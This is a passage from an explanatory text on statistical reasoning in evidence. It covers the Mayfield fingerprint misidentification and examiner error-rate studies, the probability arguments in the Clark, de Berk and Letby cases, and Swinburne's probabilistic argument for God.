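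Some countries, including Spain, required 12 matching points. That rule might not have prevented the mistake, because Green thought he had found 15. One of the OIG's consultants argued that it would have prevented it if the examiners had counted only points that really agreed. Another thought the examiners had spent too much effort counting points and too little looking at the ridges between them.

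### How the match grew from ten points to fifteen

Ten of Green's 15 points were real similarities between Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints. Both prints had ridges that ended or split in roughly the same ten places, with the same number of ridges in between. DOJ OIG's *Assessment of the Causes* calls this extremely unusual. Its investigators found no systematic study of how often it happens, and the closest published examples had only eight or nine points in common.

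The other five points corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. The OIG concluded that Green had reasoned in a circle, because once he thought the prints matched, he used Mayfield's clear print to decide what the blurred one showed. The best evidence for this is that he changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked for the computer before he saw Mayfield's print. The changes made the features fit Mayfield's print better, but his original reading was correct in four of the five cases.

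The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and specks between the ridges. Wieners found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots appeared in only one of the FBI's prints of Mayfield's finger and were missing from another taken the same day. The examiners counted details that agreed and ignored many that didn't, although the print was as blurred where the details agreed as where they didn't.

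The examiners explained the larger differences one at a time. They attributed the upper left part to a second touch, even though the ridges ran smoothly across the gap and the pressure looked the same on both sides. The OIG thought each explanation plausible but found that a match required too many of them. For example, if a match depends on five independent explanations, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%.

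Green, Massey and Wieners did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match. By the time the Spanish police objected, the laboratory knew his religion and his link to a convicted terrorist. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have looked again more sceptically if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. The OIG concluded that knowing these facts about Mayfield probably contributed to the delay in finding the error.

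A fact about a suspect does not change the ridges on his finger, even when it is relevant to his guilt. If an examiner becomes more confident in a match because of that fact, and a jury then adds the fact to the fingerprint evidence, the jury counts that fact twice.

### Why large databases produce close matches

The FBI's databases held about 470 million individual fingerprints. Suppose that one finger in 100 million resembles the print on the bag closely enough to mislead an examiner. If police compare the print with all ten fingers of one innocent suspect, the chance of such a resemblance is 1 in 10 million. If they search 470 million prints from innocent people, they should expect four or five, and the chance of finding at least one is about 99%. This can happen even if the real culprit is not on file, and Daoud wasn't. The software selects the most similar prints, so it puts the most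 misleading ones on the examiner's list.

On the same assumption, about 640 of the 6.4 billion people alive in 2004 had a finger like that. The resemblance alone was no reason to suspect Mayfield more than the others, most of whom had never given the FBI their fingerprints.

Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistakes by certified examiners, told the OIG that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications. All but one began with a computer search. This is what one would expect if searches turn up misleading prints, but it does not give an error rate, since Smith did not say how many correct identifications also began with a search.

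Examiners call these prints close non-matches. *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training* (Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues, 2022) describes how Koehler and Liu put two such pairs into compulsory tests for examiners from 125 Chinese agencies. The false positive rate was 15.9% for one pair and 28.1% for the other. It was only 2.2% in an earlier test of 158 experts, which included five close non-matches from a database of about 600 million images. The risk of a false match varies from pair to pair. Eldridge and colleagues have since collected about 5,500 prints from known donors, along with the closest non-matches they could find, so that examiners can practise on them.

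### Black-box studies

In a black-box study, researchers give examiners pairs of prints from known sources and record how often the examiners are right, without investigating how they reached their answers. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, credits one such study, run by the FBI and the research organization Noblis, with an immediate and lasting effect on the courts. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the results of that study, which tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs each, from a pool of 744. The examiners made a false identification in 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints, and a false exclusion in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same finger.

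About seven months later, the researchers gave 72 of the examiners some of the same pairs again. These examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*). Most of the changed answers became inconclusive.

The FBI has since replaced its database with a larger and more powerful one, which might be expected to find more close non-matches. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, therefore tested 156 examiners on prints from searches of the new system. Each examiner was assigned 20 pairs from the same finger and 80 from different people, without knowing the proportions. These were their 14,224 answers:

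| Answer | Same finger | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The researchers found no evidence that the new database had increased false identifications. One examiner made more than half of them, so the rate for everyone else was less than half the overall rate.

Roughly 20 of about 1,800 identifications were wrong. That share, just over 1%, was higher than the false positive rate, as with Finley's false alarms. If only one comparison in a hundred had been between prints from the same finger, about a quarter of the identifications would have been wrong at the same rates. An examiner comparing a print with those of 20 candidates is in a similar position, since at least 19 of them are usually the wrong person.

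Dividing 62.6% by 0.2% gives a likelihood ratio of about 300 for an identification. This is an average across clear and blurred prints and careful and careless examiners, so an identification from a very clear print deserves more weight, and one from a print like the one on the Madrid bag deserves less.

### How to count inconclusive answers

The error rates also depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. These are the rates from the 2025 results under three methods:

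| Treatment of inconclusive answers | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Leave them out, with prints of no value | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| Count them as errors | 13% | 22% |

An inconclusive answer makes no claim about who left the print, so in one sense it can't be false. Some prints are too poor to support a conclusion, and treating caution as an error would encourage examiners to guess. The FBI ran this risk in 2004, when its examiners rarely reported an inconclusive result if both prints were good enough to compare. The OIG worried that an examiner in that position could make a false identification for fear of missing a terrorist.

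But an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to every difficult comparison would never make a false match or a false exclusion on one. The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich have argued that "inconclusive" is itself an error when the print contains enough information for a conclusion. It can also harm an innocent suspect whom a better examiner would have excluded.

For a juror who has heard an identification, the choice between these methods matters less than it seems, because the identification has a likelihood ratio of about 300 however the inconclusive answers are classified. By the same calculation, an inconclusive answer has a ratio of about 1.4 in favour of the prints coming from the same finger, so it is almost no evidence either way. But if examiners answer "inconclusive" more readily in tests than in real cases, the tests would make their identifications look more reliable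 than they are, which would be a serious problem for the juror.

### From tests to casework

Examiners might well be more cautious in a test. Those in the 2025 study were volunteers who had answered an open invitation, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), and knew that researchers would score them. To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that examiners could not skip a difficult pair, but some stopped before the end. About 9% of the planned comparisons have no answer. The missing answers could bias the error rates if the examiners who stopped were less accurate than the rest. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* addresses this problem.

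Other differences could make errors rarer in casework than in the tests. A laboratory normally has a second examiner verify an identification before reporting it, whereas the error rates in the tests come from individual examiners' answers. Examiners may also take more care when someone could go to prison.

A more realistic method is to slip test prints into ordinary casework without telling the examiners. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, describes a study of this kind in which examiners made no false identifications. The computer search put the right person among its first ten candidates only 41.7% of the time, so in most searches all ten were wrong. Blind tests avoid examiners behaving differently because they know they are being watched, but a laboratory would need thousands of these tests to measure an error rate of 0.2%.

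### When a second opinion is not independent

Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed that the print was Mayfield's. Their judgments weren't independent, because they all looked at the same misleading pair of prints and each later examiner knew what the earlier ones had concluded. If each had independently had a 0.2% chance of making the mistake, all four would have made it less than once in 10 billion cases.

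The OIG did not find enough evidence to say that this knowledge had biased Massey, who declined to be interviewed. It gave weight to the fact that Moses, who did not work for the FBI and had no reason to defer to it, reached the same conclusion. But Moses also knew the FBI's answer, so his conclusion was not independent of it. He later recalled that, after finding eight matching points, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

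Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him. He also told the OIG that in about three years as unit chief he had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. In the retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners failed to repeat about 11% of their own identifications. The test prints may have been harder than those in most cases, but verifiers who judged the prints independently would probably have disagreed with the first examiner at least occasionally.

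In 2006, Dror and two colleagues used the Mayfield case to test the effect of misleading information. They showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had identified as a match in a real case years earlier, but said it was the FBI's mistaken match from Madrid. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide and one gave the original answer. If examiners changed 11% of their identifications even without misleading information, the probability that four or more of the five would change by chance would be less than 1 in 1,000.

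More ordinary information had a weaker effect. In another experiment, Dror and David Charlton told six examiners, for example, that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed 4 of 24 earlier decisions, but two or three changes would have been unsurprising even without such information. Both experiments were small, and the Madrid story was an unusually strong hint.

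The OIG recommended that examiners record the features of a crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's, so that later changes like Green's would be visible. It also recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. It said that when another laboratory disagrees, the original laboratory should find out why and give the prints to someone who has not already taken a position. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator advises laboratories to keep irrelevant details about the suspect from examiners.

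The tests suggest that blind verification would catch most false identifications. In the 2011 study, other examiners who independently compared the same pairs caught every false identification, and in Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues' study, no two examiners made the same one. Errors on close non-matches are harder to catch because the same pair can mislead both examiners. On the pair that 28.1% of the Chinese examiners got wrong, two examiners working separately would both make the false identification about 8% of the time.

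## Clusters of deaths: crime or coincidence?

In some murder trials, unlike the Madrid fingerprint case, the main dispute is whether anyone committed a crime. Two babies die in the same family, or an unusual number of patients die while a particular nurse is on duty, and the deaths may be murders or natural. Prosecutors have sometimes tried to rule out natural causes by telling the court how unlikely so many deaths would be by chance. Courts in England and the Netherlands each convicted a woman after hearing such a figure, and both convictions were later overturned.

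### Sally Clark and 1 in 73 million

In November 1999, a jury in Chester convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons. Christopher had died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks, and Harry in January 1998, aged 8 weeks. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), nobody had noticed any suspicious injury while the boys were alive, and the doctors who testified disagreed about the causes of death.

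Roy Meadow, a paediatrician testifying for the prosecution, told the jury how rarely two babies in such a family die of cot death, the sudden death of a baby for which doctors can find no cause. A government-funded study had put the chance of one cot death at 1 in 8,543 in families with none of three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no wage earner and a young mother. Meadow multiplied this figure by itself:

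1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million

He said it would happen about once in a hundred years, given about 700,000 births a year in England, Wales and Scotland. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner in the Grand National, a British horse race, four years running.

Two deaths in one family, unlike separate horse races, may not be independent. Squaring the figure is correct only if a first cot death does not change the chance of a second. Brothers share genes and a home, and the study included a warning that its figures did not allow for causes that run in families beyond the three factors.

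A hidden risk in a few families is enough to make the squared figure far too low. Suppose that 1 in 100 of these low-risk families has an unknown inherited condition that kills 1 baby in 100, while the other families have a risk of about 1 in 58,000. The average risk is still 1 in 8,543, but the chance of two cot deaths in a randomly chosen family with two babies is about 1 in a million. That is 73 times higher than the squared figure, because nearly all the double deaths happen in families with the condition.

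Later data also suggest that a second death is much more likely than a first. Garstang, Campbell and Cohen (2020), in *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy*, examined a British programme for families who had already lost a baby suddenly. Among their later babies, the rate of sudden unexpected death was 3.93 per 1,000, or about 1 in 250. Multiplying 1 in 8,543 by that rate would give about 1 in 2.2 million. This isn't an estimate for the Clarks, because many of the families probably had risk factors that the Clarks lacked, and doctors could identify the causes of some of the deaths.

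One of the study's editors told the jury that squaring the figure was an illegitimate oversimplification. The jurors saw the study's table of risks but not the text that explained its limits. The judge warned them that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics".

### Comparing two rare explanations

Even a correct probability of two cot deaths would not have shown whether Clark was guilty. Two babies had died, so something very unusual had happened whether she was guilty or innocent. A mother murdering two babies is also very rare. To treat 1 in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent is the prosecutor's fallacy, and the jury needed to know which of the two rare explanations was less rare:

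odds of murder = (probability of two murders ÷ probability of two cot deaths) × likelihood ratio for the medical evidence

The mathematician Ray Hill, in *Multiple sudden infant deaths* (2004), estimated that double cot deaths are 4.5 to 9 times as common as double infant murders. On those figures, the probability that Clark had murdered both boys was 10% to 18% before anyone considered the medical evidence. The medical evidence would have needed a likelihood ratio of 220 to 440 to raise that probability to 98%.

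Hill's estimate is uncertain because some deaths recorded as cot deaths may be undetected murders, and some murder convictions may be wrong. The formula also leaves out other possibilities, such as two deaths from an undiagnosed illness, or one natural death and one murder. But only a very large error in the counts would bring the odds anywhere near 73 million to 1.

### The laboratory results that freed Clark

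The statistics were not the main reason for Clark's release. At her first appeal, in October 2000, the judges agreed that the figure of 1 in 73 million was "no help" in deciding whether the deaths were natural, but they upheld the convictions because they thought the other evidence was overwhelming.

Her husband and other supporters kept looking for evidence. Hospital records turned out to contain laboratory results that neither side's lawyers had known about. Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined Harry, had sent samples for testing the day after the boy died. The laboratory found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several places, including the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. A pathologist called by the defence concluded that an infection had probably killed Harry. Doctors consulted by the prosecution disagreed, and some suspected that the samples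 had been contaminated.

In January 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions without having to decide who was right. It did so because a jury that knew about the infection might have reached a different verdict on Harry, and the evidence about Christopher would not have justified a murder conviction by itself. The court also thought the statistical evidence would probably have been enough for a successful appeal, according to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a summary of the judgment for lawyers.

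### Lucia de Berk and 1 in 342 million

In 2003, a Dutch court convicted Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, of four murders and three attempted murders. The following year, an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven. De Berk had been under suspicion at her hospital for some months because of gossip about her troubled childhood and striking personality. After a child died suddenly in her care, the hospital identified eight further deaths and resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious. Investigators looked for more at other places she had worked.

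Henk Elffers, a criminologist with a degree in mathematics, calculated how likely it was that so many incidents would fall on her shifts by chance. He used counts from three wards:

| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents on her shifts | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
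| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |

For the Juliana ward, the chance that the first incident would fall on one of her shifts was 142/1,029. The chance that the second would fall on another was 141/1,028, and so on for all eight. Multiplied together, these chances came to 1 in 9 million. Elffers multiplied that by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because the same pattern could have appeared for any of them, and got about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the probabilities for the three wards and got 1 in 342 million.

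Each of the three figures is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Multiplying p-values makes innocent people look guilty if they have worked in many places. A p-value of 1 in 2 is completely ordinary, but a nurse who had one on each of 20 wards would end up with a product of about 1 in a million. A standard correction, devised by the statistician R. A. Fisher, asks how often three p-values would have such a small product by chance. If the product is c, the answer is:

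c × (1 − ln c + (ln c)² ÷ 2)

For de Berk this gives about 1 in 1.6 million, so the multiplication alone had exaggerated the figure by a factor of about 200.

The Juliana incidents had also prompted the wider investigation, so they could not serve as an independent test of the suspicion. If we leave them out and combine the two Red Cross wards correctly, the figure is about 1 in 130.

Elffers's model also assumed that incidents were equally likely on every shift, so that innocent nurses would differ only by luck. Over the three wards, a nurse with de Berk's 201 shifts would then have about 3.1 of the 27 incidents on average, and the chance of having 14 or more, as she did, would be about 1 in 180,000. Richard Gill, Piet Groeneboom and Peter de Jong (2018) considered the case where innocent nurses have different underlying rates. If those rates follow a particular curve, in which most nurses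 are below the average and a few are far above it, the probability of 14 or more incidents is (3.1/4.1)¹⁴, or about 1 in 49. This figure also depends on an assumption, because nobody had measured how much the rates varied. But the comparison shows how much the original result depended on assuming that they did not vary.

The counts were biased too. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), written by Green, Gill and colleagues for the Royal Statistical Society, reports that the probability may have been as high as 1 in 25 after accounting for all these problems. That is nearly 14 million times the figure given in court. Doctors also re-examined the medical evidence, including weak toxicological evidence that de Berk had poisoned two patients, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

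### Patterns chosen after seeing the data

If 1,000 events are scattered at random over a year, the chance that 8 or more fall on one particular day is less than 1%, but the chance that this happens on at least one day of the year is more than 93%. Green and colleagues use this example to explain why an investigator who finds a cluster and then calculates its probability will overestimate how surprising it is. The world has so many nurses and doctors that even a 1-in-10-million coincidence will probably happen to some of them.

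Clark's prosecutors relied on a list of similarities between the boys' deaths. Both boys died at about the same age, at about half past nine in the evening and soon after a feed. Each time, their mother was alone with the baby and their father was away or about to travel for work. The Court of Appeal thought most of this worthless. Young babies spend much of their time alone with their mothers, and one can always find some loose similarity between two evenings in the same household. If the boys had died at different times of day, the list would have included something else.

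A cluster of deaths can still be important evidence, but the prior probability of murder is very low. Green and colleagues put the odds that any particular health worker is a serial killer on the order of one in millions. If the prior probability is 1 in 5 million and the cluster is a million times more probable under murder than under chance, the probability of murder is still only about 17%. In 1988, a Maryland judge acquitted the nurse Jane Bolding of murder, although 57 cardiac arrests had occurred when she was the primary nurse and an epidemiologist had put the probability of this happening by chance at 1 in 100 trillion. The judge said the state had at most placed her at the scene.

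The case against Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted of 15 murders in 2000, included more than a high death rate. Police found altered wills and evidence that he had given healthy patients lethal doses of sedatives and falsified their records. Investigators think he may have killed as many as 250 people, and statisticians have argued that routine monitoring of death rates would have exposed him years earlier. An unusual death rate can therefore justify an investigation even when it isn't enough to convict.

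### Deciding which deaths are suspicious

Before counting suspicious deaths, somebody has to decide which deaths are suspicious. Doctors often can't be sure why a very ill patient died, and their judgment can depend on what they know about the people involved. In an experiment by Itiel Dror and colleagues, forensic pathologists read about a child's death and its autopsy findings. They were more likely to call it a homicide when told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than when told that the child was white and in a grandmother's care. Some pathologists replied that the identity of the carer is relevant. But when investigating whether a particular nurse is dangerous, the nurse's presence must not be a reason for classifying a death as suspicious.

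Suppose a nurse works a quarter of the shifts on a ward and is present at 20 of its 80 deaths, exactly as many as expected. The notes on all 80 are equally ambiguous. Reviewers who know that she is under suspicion label 60% of the deaths on her shifts as suspicious, but only 20% of the others. This gives 12 suspicious deaths on her shifts and 12 on the rest, so the rate of such deaths per shift appears three times as high when she is working. The probability of at least 12 of the 24 falling on her shifts by chance is about 1 in 140, even though she did not affect any patient's risk of dying.

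Similarly, Williams first decided that Christopher Clark had died of a lung infection, but changed his mind after concluding that somebody had shaken Christopher's brother, Harry. The prosecution then presented both deaths as unnatural, using each as evidence that the other was too.

### Differences between shifts

A fair comparison also has to allow for more deaths occurring on some shifts than others. At one hospital described by Green and colleagues, most deaths occurred, or were at least recorded, in the morning, when the most nurses were on duty. If 60% of a ward's deaths happen on the morning shift and 20% on each of the other two, a nurse who works only mornings will have three times as many deaths per shift as one who works only nights.

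De Berk may have been present at more deaths partly because she was a good nurse. Conscientious nurses check their patients more often and stay longer at the end of a shift, so they are more likely to be there when somebody discovers a death. Her hospital also gave her harder tasks as she gained qualifications. At about the same time, it began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward, and deaths there rose.

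The cause may also have nothing to do with the staff. On one English neonatal ward, an apparent rise in deaths aroused suspicion until a statistician worked out when it had begun and a doctor recognised the date as when the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula. In Clark's case there were no shifts to compare, but the calculation had an equivalent flaw, because it ignored unknown differences between families.

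### The Royal Statistical Society's advice

The Royal Statistical Society, the British professional body for statisticians, had protested to the Lord Chancellor about the use of statistics in Clark's case. In the society's 2022 report, Green and colleagues advise investigators to consider every plausible cause of a cluster before concentrating on one person. Investigators should look for changes in patients, staffing, policy and record-keeping, and for evidence against their favoured theory. Their expert advisers should be independent of the hospital, because managers may prefer to blame one employee rather than their own decisions.

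The report's main remedy for bias is to withhold information from some people until they have made their judgments. For example, one group of doctors could review every death on a ward over a fixed period, using notes with the staff's names removed, and record which deaths they could not explain. Somebody else would then compare their list with the duty roster. This would have prevented the labelling error in the example of the 80 deaths. Withholding information can't correct for differences between shifts, so the analysts must also compare mornings with mornings, and allow for variation between nurses and for the number of comparisons tried.

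The report recommends that experts in court state the strengths and limits of statistical evidence, and that lawyers watch for the effects of a biased investigation. It suggests that judges may need to caution juries. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases* adds that all parties should consult professional statisticians and call only properly qualified experts.

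A hospital that suspects a nurse may have to act before a careful investigation is finished. Moving an innocent nurse to other duties does much less harm than imprisoning one, so a fairly low probability of guilt can justify the move, just as a fairly low chance of a storm can justify a warning.

### The Lucy Letby case

Juries in England convicted the neonatal nurse Lucy Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others at the Countess of Chester Hospital between June 2015 and June 2016. Most of the verdicts came in August 2023, and in July 2024 a second jury convicted her of another attempted murder. She is serving 15 whole-life terms and says she is innocent.

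The Week's *Lucy Letby* describes several kinds of evidence that the prosecution used. Medical experts said that someone had deliberately harmed the babies, and colleagues testified about behaviour that had made them suspicious. Police found handwritten notes with phrases such as "I AM EVIL I DID THIS", which her defence attributed to distress. The jury also saw a chart of 25 suspicious incidents. Letby was on duty for all 25, while none of the other 37 nurses was there for more than seven.

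In *The Lessons of the Lucy Letby Case*, a series sympathetic to Letby, Hammond quotes statisticians who object that the chart left out many other deaths and collapses from the same period. According to The Justice Gap, a legal affairs magazine, Hammond counted at least 35 that should have been included. Letby's presence at all 25 incidents on the chart would be striking if investigators selected them without knowing who was on duty, but it would mean much less if her presence influenced the selection.

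The medical evidence is also in dispute. In February 2025, an international panel led by the neonatologist Shoo Lee reported on 17 babies and attributed every death or injury to natural causes or poor care.

The Crown Prosecution Service has replied that two juries convicted Letby and that three appeal judges rejected her argument that the prosecution's expert evidence was flawed. In *Lucy Letby v R* (2024), the Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal against her 2023 convictions. The judges also declined to admit Lee's evidence about skin discolouration as a sign of air in a baby's bloodstream, because they found that the prosecution's experts had not based that diagnosis on discolouration alone. In October 2024, the court refused her permission to appeal against her later conviction. The panel's full report came after both decisions.

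In January 2026, prosecutors decided not to charge Letby over further allegations because the evidence did not meet their test. In September, a public inquiry led by Lady Justice Thirlwall found "a complete failure" to protect babies at the hospital, as Pilling, Barlow and Payne report in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (2026). Thirlwall said managers should act when they suspect a member of staff of deliberate harm, without waiting for colleagues to be sure of guilt. The inquiry examined how the hospital had responded and did not retry the case.

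The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has been considering the convictions since Letby's lawyers first applied in February 2025. It can send a case back to the appeal court if new evidence or argument creates a "real possibility" that the court will overturn the conviction. The CCRC's *Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review* (2026) explains that the commission does not decide guilt. According to IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026), her lawyers asked for an urgent review in November 2026, citing reported clinical safety concerns involving a prosecution expert, Peter Hindmarsh, and alleged failures to disclose information.

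The Metropolitan Police are also making enquiries on the Commission's instructions and opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that officers are understood to be examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his trial evidence. In early December 2026, the review was still under way and the convictions stood.

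## Swinburne's argument that God probably exists

A detective finds John's fingerprints on a burgled safe and a lot of money hidden in his house. Somebody saw John nearby at the time. Each clue could have an innocent explanation, but together they make it probable that John robbed the safe. The Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne (1986) argues in *Evidence for God* that people should judge theism the same way. Theism is the hypothesis that there is a God, an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good person who made the universe. Swinburne's clues include the existence of the universe, the regularity of its laws and the fact that people are conscious.

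The detective could instead suppose that Brown planted the fingerprints, Smith dressed up as John and Robinson hid the money, each without knowing about the others. This would produce exactly the same clues. Swinburne rejects this story because it needs three people and three deeds to explain what could be explained by one of each. In his view, a good hypothesis must be simple and must make the evidence much more likely than it would otherwise be.

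A real detective would also reject the story because framing a stranger is much rarer than burglary. If each of the three men had a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing his part, and they acted independently, the chance that all three would do so is 1 in a billion. Experience of crime helps to set these prior probabilities, but nobody has any experience of how universes begin. The argument about God therefore has to rely much more on simplicity than the case against John does.

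### Raising a probability and passing one half

Swinburne sets out the full argument in *The Existence of God*, published in 1979 and revised in 2004. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of inductive argument, as Jäger (2017) explains in *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*. A C-inductive argument makes a hypothesis more probable than it was before, while a P-inductive argument makes it more than 50% probable.

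A smoke alarm that raises the probability of a fire from 0.1% to 8.7% provides a C-inductive argument for a fire. If a second, independent alarm raises it to 90%, the two alarms together provide a P-inductive argument. Swinburne thinks the universe, its laws and human consciousness each provide a C-inductive argument for God's existence. He concedes that none of them makes God's existence probable by itself, so a critic who shows this has not refuted him.

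But a C-inductive argument can be very weak. For example, evidence that raised the probability of theism from one in a million to two in a million would provide one. Both sides can also have C-inductive arguments. According to Golding's review, *The Existence of God, 2d ed*, Swinburne accepts that suffering lowers the probability of theism somewhat.

### Why Swinburne thinks theism is simple

The calculation starts with the intrinsic probability of theism, which is the probability it is said to have from its content alone, before any evidence. Swinburne (2012), in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*, holds that this depends on scope and simplicity. A hypothesis has large scope if it makes many claims or very precise ones, which gives it more ways to be wrong. For example, "John robbed the safe at 2.15 a.m." is less probable than "John robbed the safe". A detective could also ask how well a hypothesis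 fits background knowledge, such as whether John has robbed safes before. But theism is meant to explain almost everything, so Swinburne thinks no background knowledge is left for it to fit.

Theism has enormous scope, but Swinburne gives this little weight because scientists accept theories about the whole universe when the laws are simple enough. For him, a simple hypothesis involves few things, of few kinds, with few properties and simple mathematical relations between them. For example, scientists say that gravity weakens with the square of distance. They could fit the same measurements with an exponent that differs from 2 only after many decimal places, but nobody thinks that law is equally probable.

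Swinburne (2010), in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, argues that God is the simplest kind of person there could be. Theism requires only one person, who has no parts. Swinburne considers unlimited power simpler than limited power because a limit, such as being able to lift a million tonnes and no more, would need explaining. God is also perfectly free, which for Swinburne means only that no irrational desires influence his choices.

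Swinburne argues that the other traditional attributes then follow. A person who can do anything must know what he can do, which requires vast knowledge, including knowledge of right and wrong. If he also has no desires that could lead him astray, he will always do good. Swinburne accepts the unusual consequence that God can't know in advance everything he will freely choose to do, because then he wouldn't be free.

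Swinburne considers theism's rivals more complicated. Polytheism involves more than one god, and a weaker god would have arbitrary limits. A first physical particle could be a single thing without parts, but it would need a particular mass and charge, and tendencies precise enough to produce a universe like ours. He concludes that theism has a much higher intrinsic probability than its rivals. He still considers that probability very low, because he thinks it most improbable, before any evidence, that anything exists at all.

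### From the universe to miracles

Swinburne orders his evidence from the general to the particular, beginning with the existence of a physical universe. Scientists explain the present positions of the planets by their earlier positions and the laws of motion. He argues that however far back scientists take such explanations, they can't explain why there are any physical things at all.

The next piece of evidence is that these things obey laws. Every electron behaves the same way everywhere, and Swinburne compares this to finding the same markings on all the coins in a region, which would suggest a common source. Newton's laws can explain why falling objects accelerate as they do near the Earth, but no wider law can explain the most general laws. Swinburne also uses the fine-tuning of physical constants as evidence.

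Swinburne accepts that evolution can explain why animals have the bodies they have. But he thinks scientists will probably never explain why one brain event causes a sensation of red and another a sensation of blue, or why evolution didn't produce "unfeeling robots". God would have a reason to give people sensations, because they would let people learn about the world and enjoy its beauty.

Swinburne counts people's awareness of moral truths as evidence, along with their opportunities to help or harm each other and form their own characters. He doesn't count the moral truths themselves, because he thinks the basic ones would hold whether or not there was a God. Reports of miracles, above all the resurrection of Jesus, come last in this part of the argument.

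Swinburne's argument requires an estimate of how likely God would be to make such a universe. In his 2012 paper, he reasons that humans are good in a way that even God is not, since they can choose between good and evil, but that they may also do great harm. He therefore judges that creating humans and not creating them are equally good kinds of action, and puts the probability that God would create them at one half. As with the principle of indifference, this probability depends on how one lists the possibilities.

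### Religious experience

Swinburne thinks the evidence apart from religious experience makes theism about as probable as not. He leaves religious experience for the end, which the philosopher Richard Gale, writing for the secular website Internet Infidels, calls a "surprising ending".

The last step relies on two principles. The principle of credulity is that things are probably as they seem, unless there is a special reason for doubt. If you seem to see a table, you should believe there is one. We can't wait for proof that appearances are reliable before trusting them, because any proof would itself rely on appearances. The principle of testimony is that other people's experiences are probably as they report them. Many people report experiences that seemed to them to be of God, so Swinburne concludes that many of these experiences are probably genuine and that God probably exists.

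He adds a condition, which The Secular Frontier's *Swinburne’s Case for God* (2011) quotes: "unless the probability of theism on other evidence is very low". He needs it because the same evidence can leave a very low probability low. If reports of religious experience were twice as probable with a God as without one (a likelihood ratio of 2), they would raise the probability that God exists from 50% to 67%, but from 1% to only about 2%.

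Golding objects that people might well imagine experiences of God even if there were no God, because they want him to exist. If reports of such experiences had a 90% chance of occurring with a God and an 80% chance without one, they would raise a 50% probability that God exists to only 53%. Golding also thinks wishful thinking could explain why people of different religions describe such different experiences. Swinburne replies that many of these people broadly agree that a power guides their lives, and that people without such experiences may be like the colour-blind. A colour-blind person can ask two others to sort the same cards by colour separately and see whether they agree, but it is much harder to devise a test like this for religious experience.

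Jäger raises a different problem. Suppose that, before considering religious experience, someone gives a 60% probability to a naturalistic hypothesis that also explains why people have such experiences. If the experiences make that hypothesis more probable, theism must end up below 40%. But they make it more probable only if they are more likely under that hypothesis than on average over all the possibilities. If they are much more likely under theism, they could make the naturalistic hypothesis less probable. The problem also doesn't arise if Swinburne is right that theism has already reached about one half, because no rival could then have 60%.

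### The numbers Swinburne gives and the ones he declines to give

*The Existence of God* contains few numbers. Swinburne suggests that if there is a God, the probability of all the evidence apart from religious experience is one third. He first concludes that the probability of theism on this evidence is at least one half, and then describes theism as "something like as probable as not". After adding religious experience, he says only that theism is more probable than not. He doesn't give a number for theism's intrinsic probability, and he calls the values he uses "arbitrary" because he thinks exact ones are impossible.

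Swinburne thinks comparisons can often replace exact values. For example, if two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the one with the higher prior probability will also have the higher posterior probability. But comparing theism with individual rivals can't show that it is more probable than not, just as a horse can be the favourite with only a 30% chance of winning.

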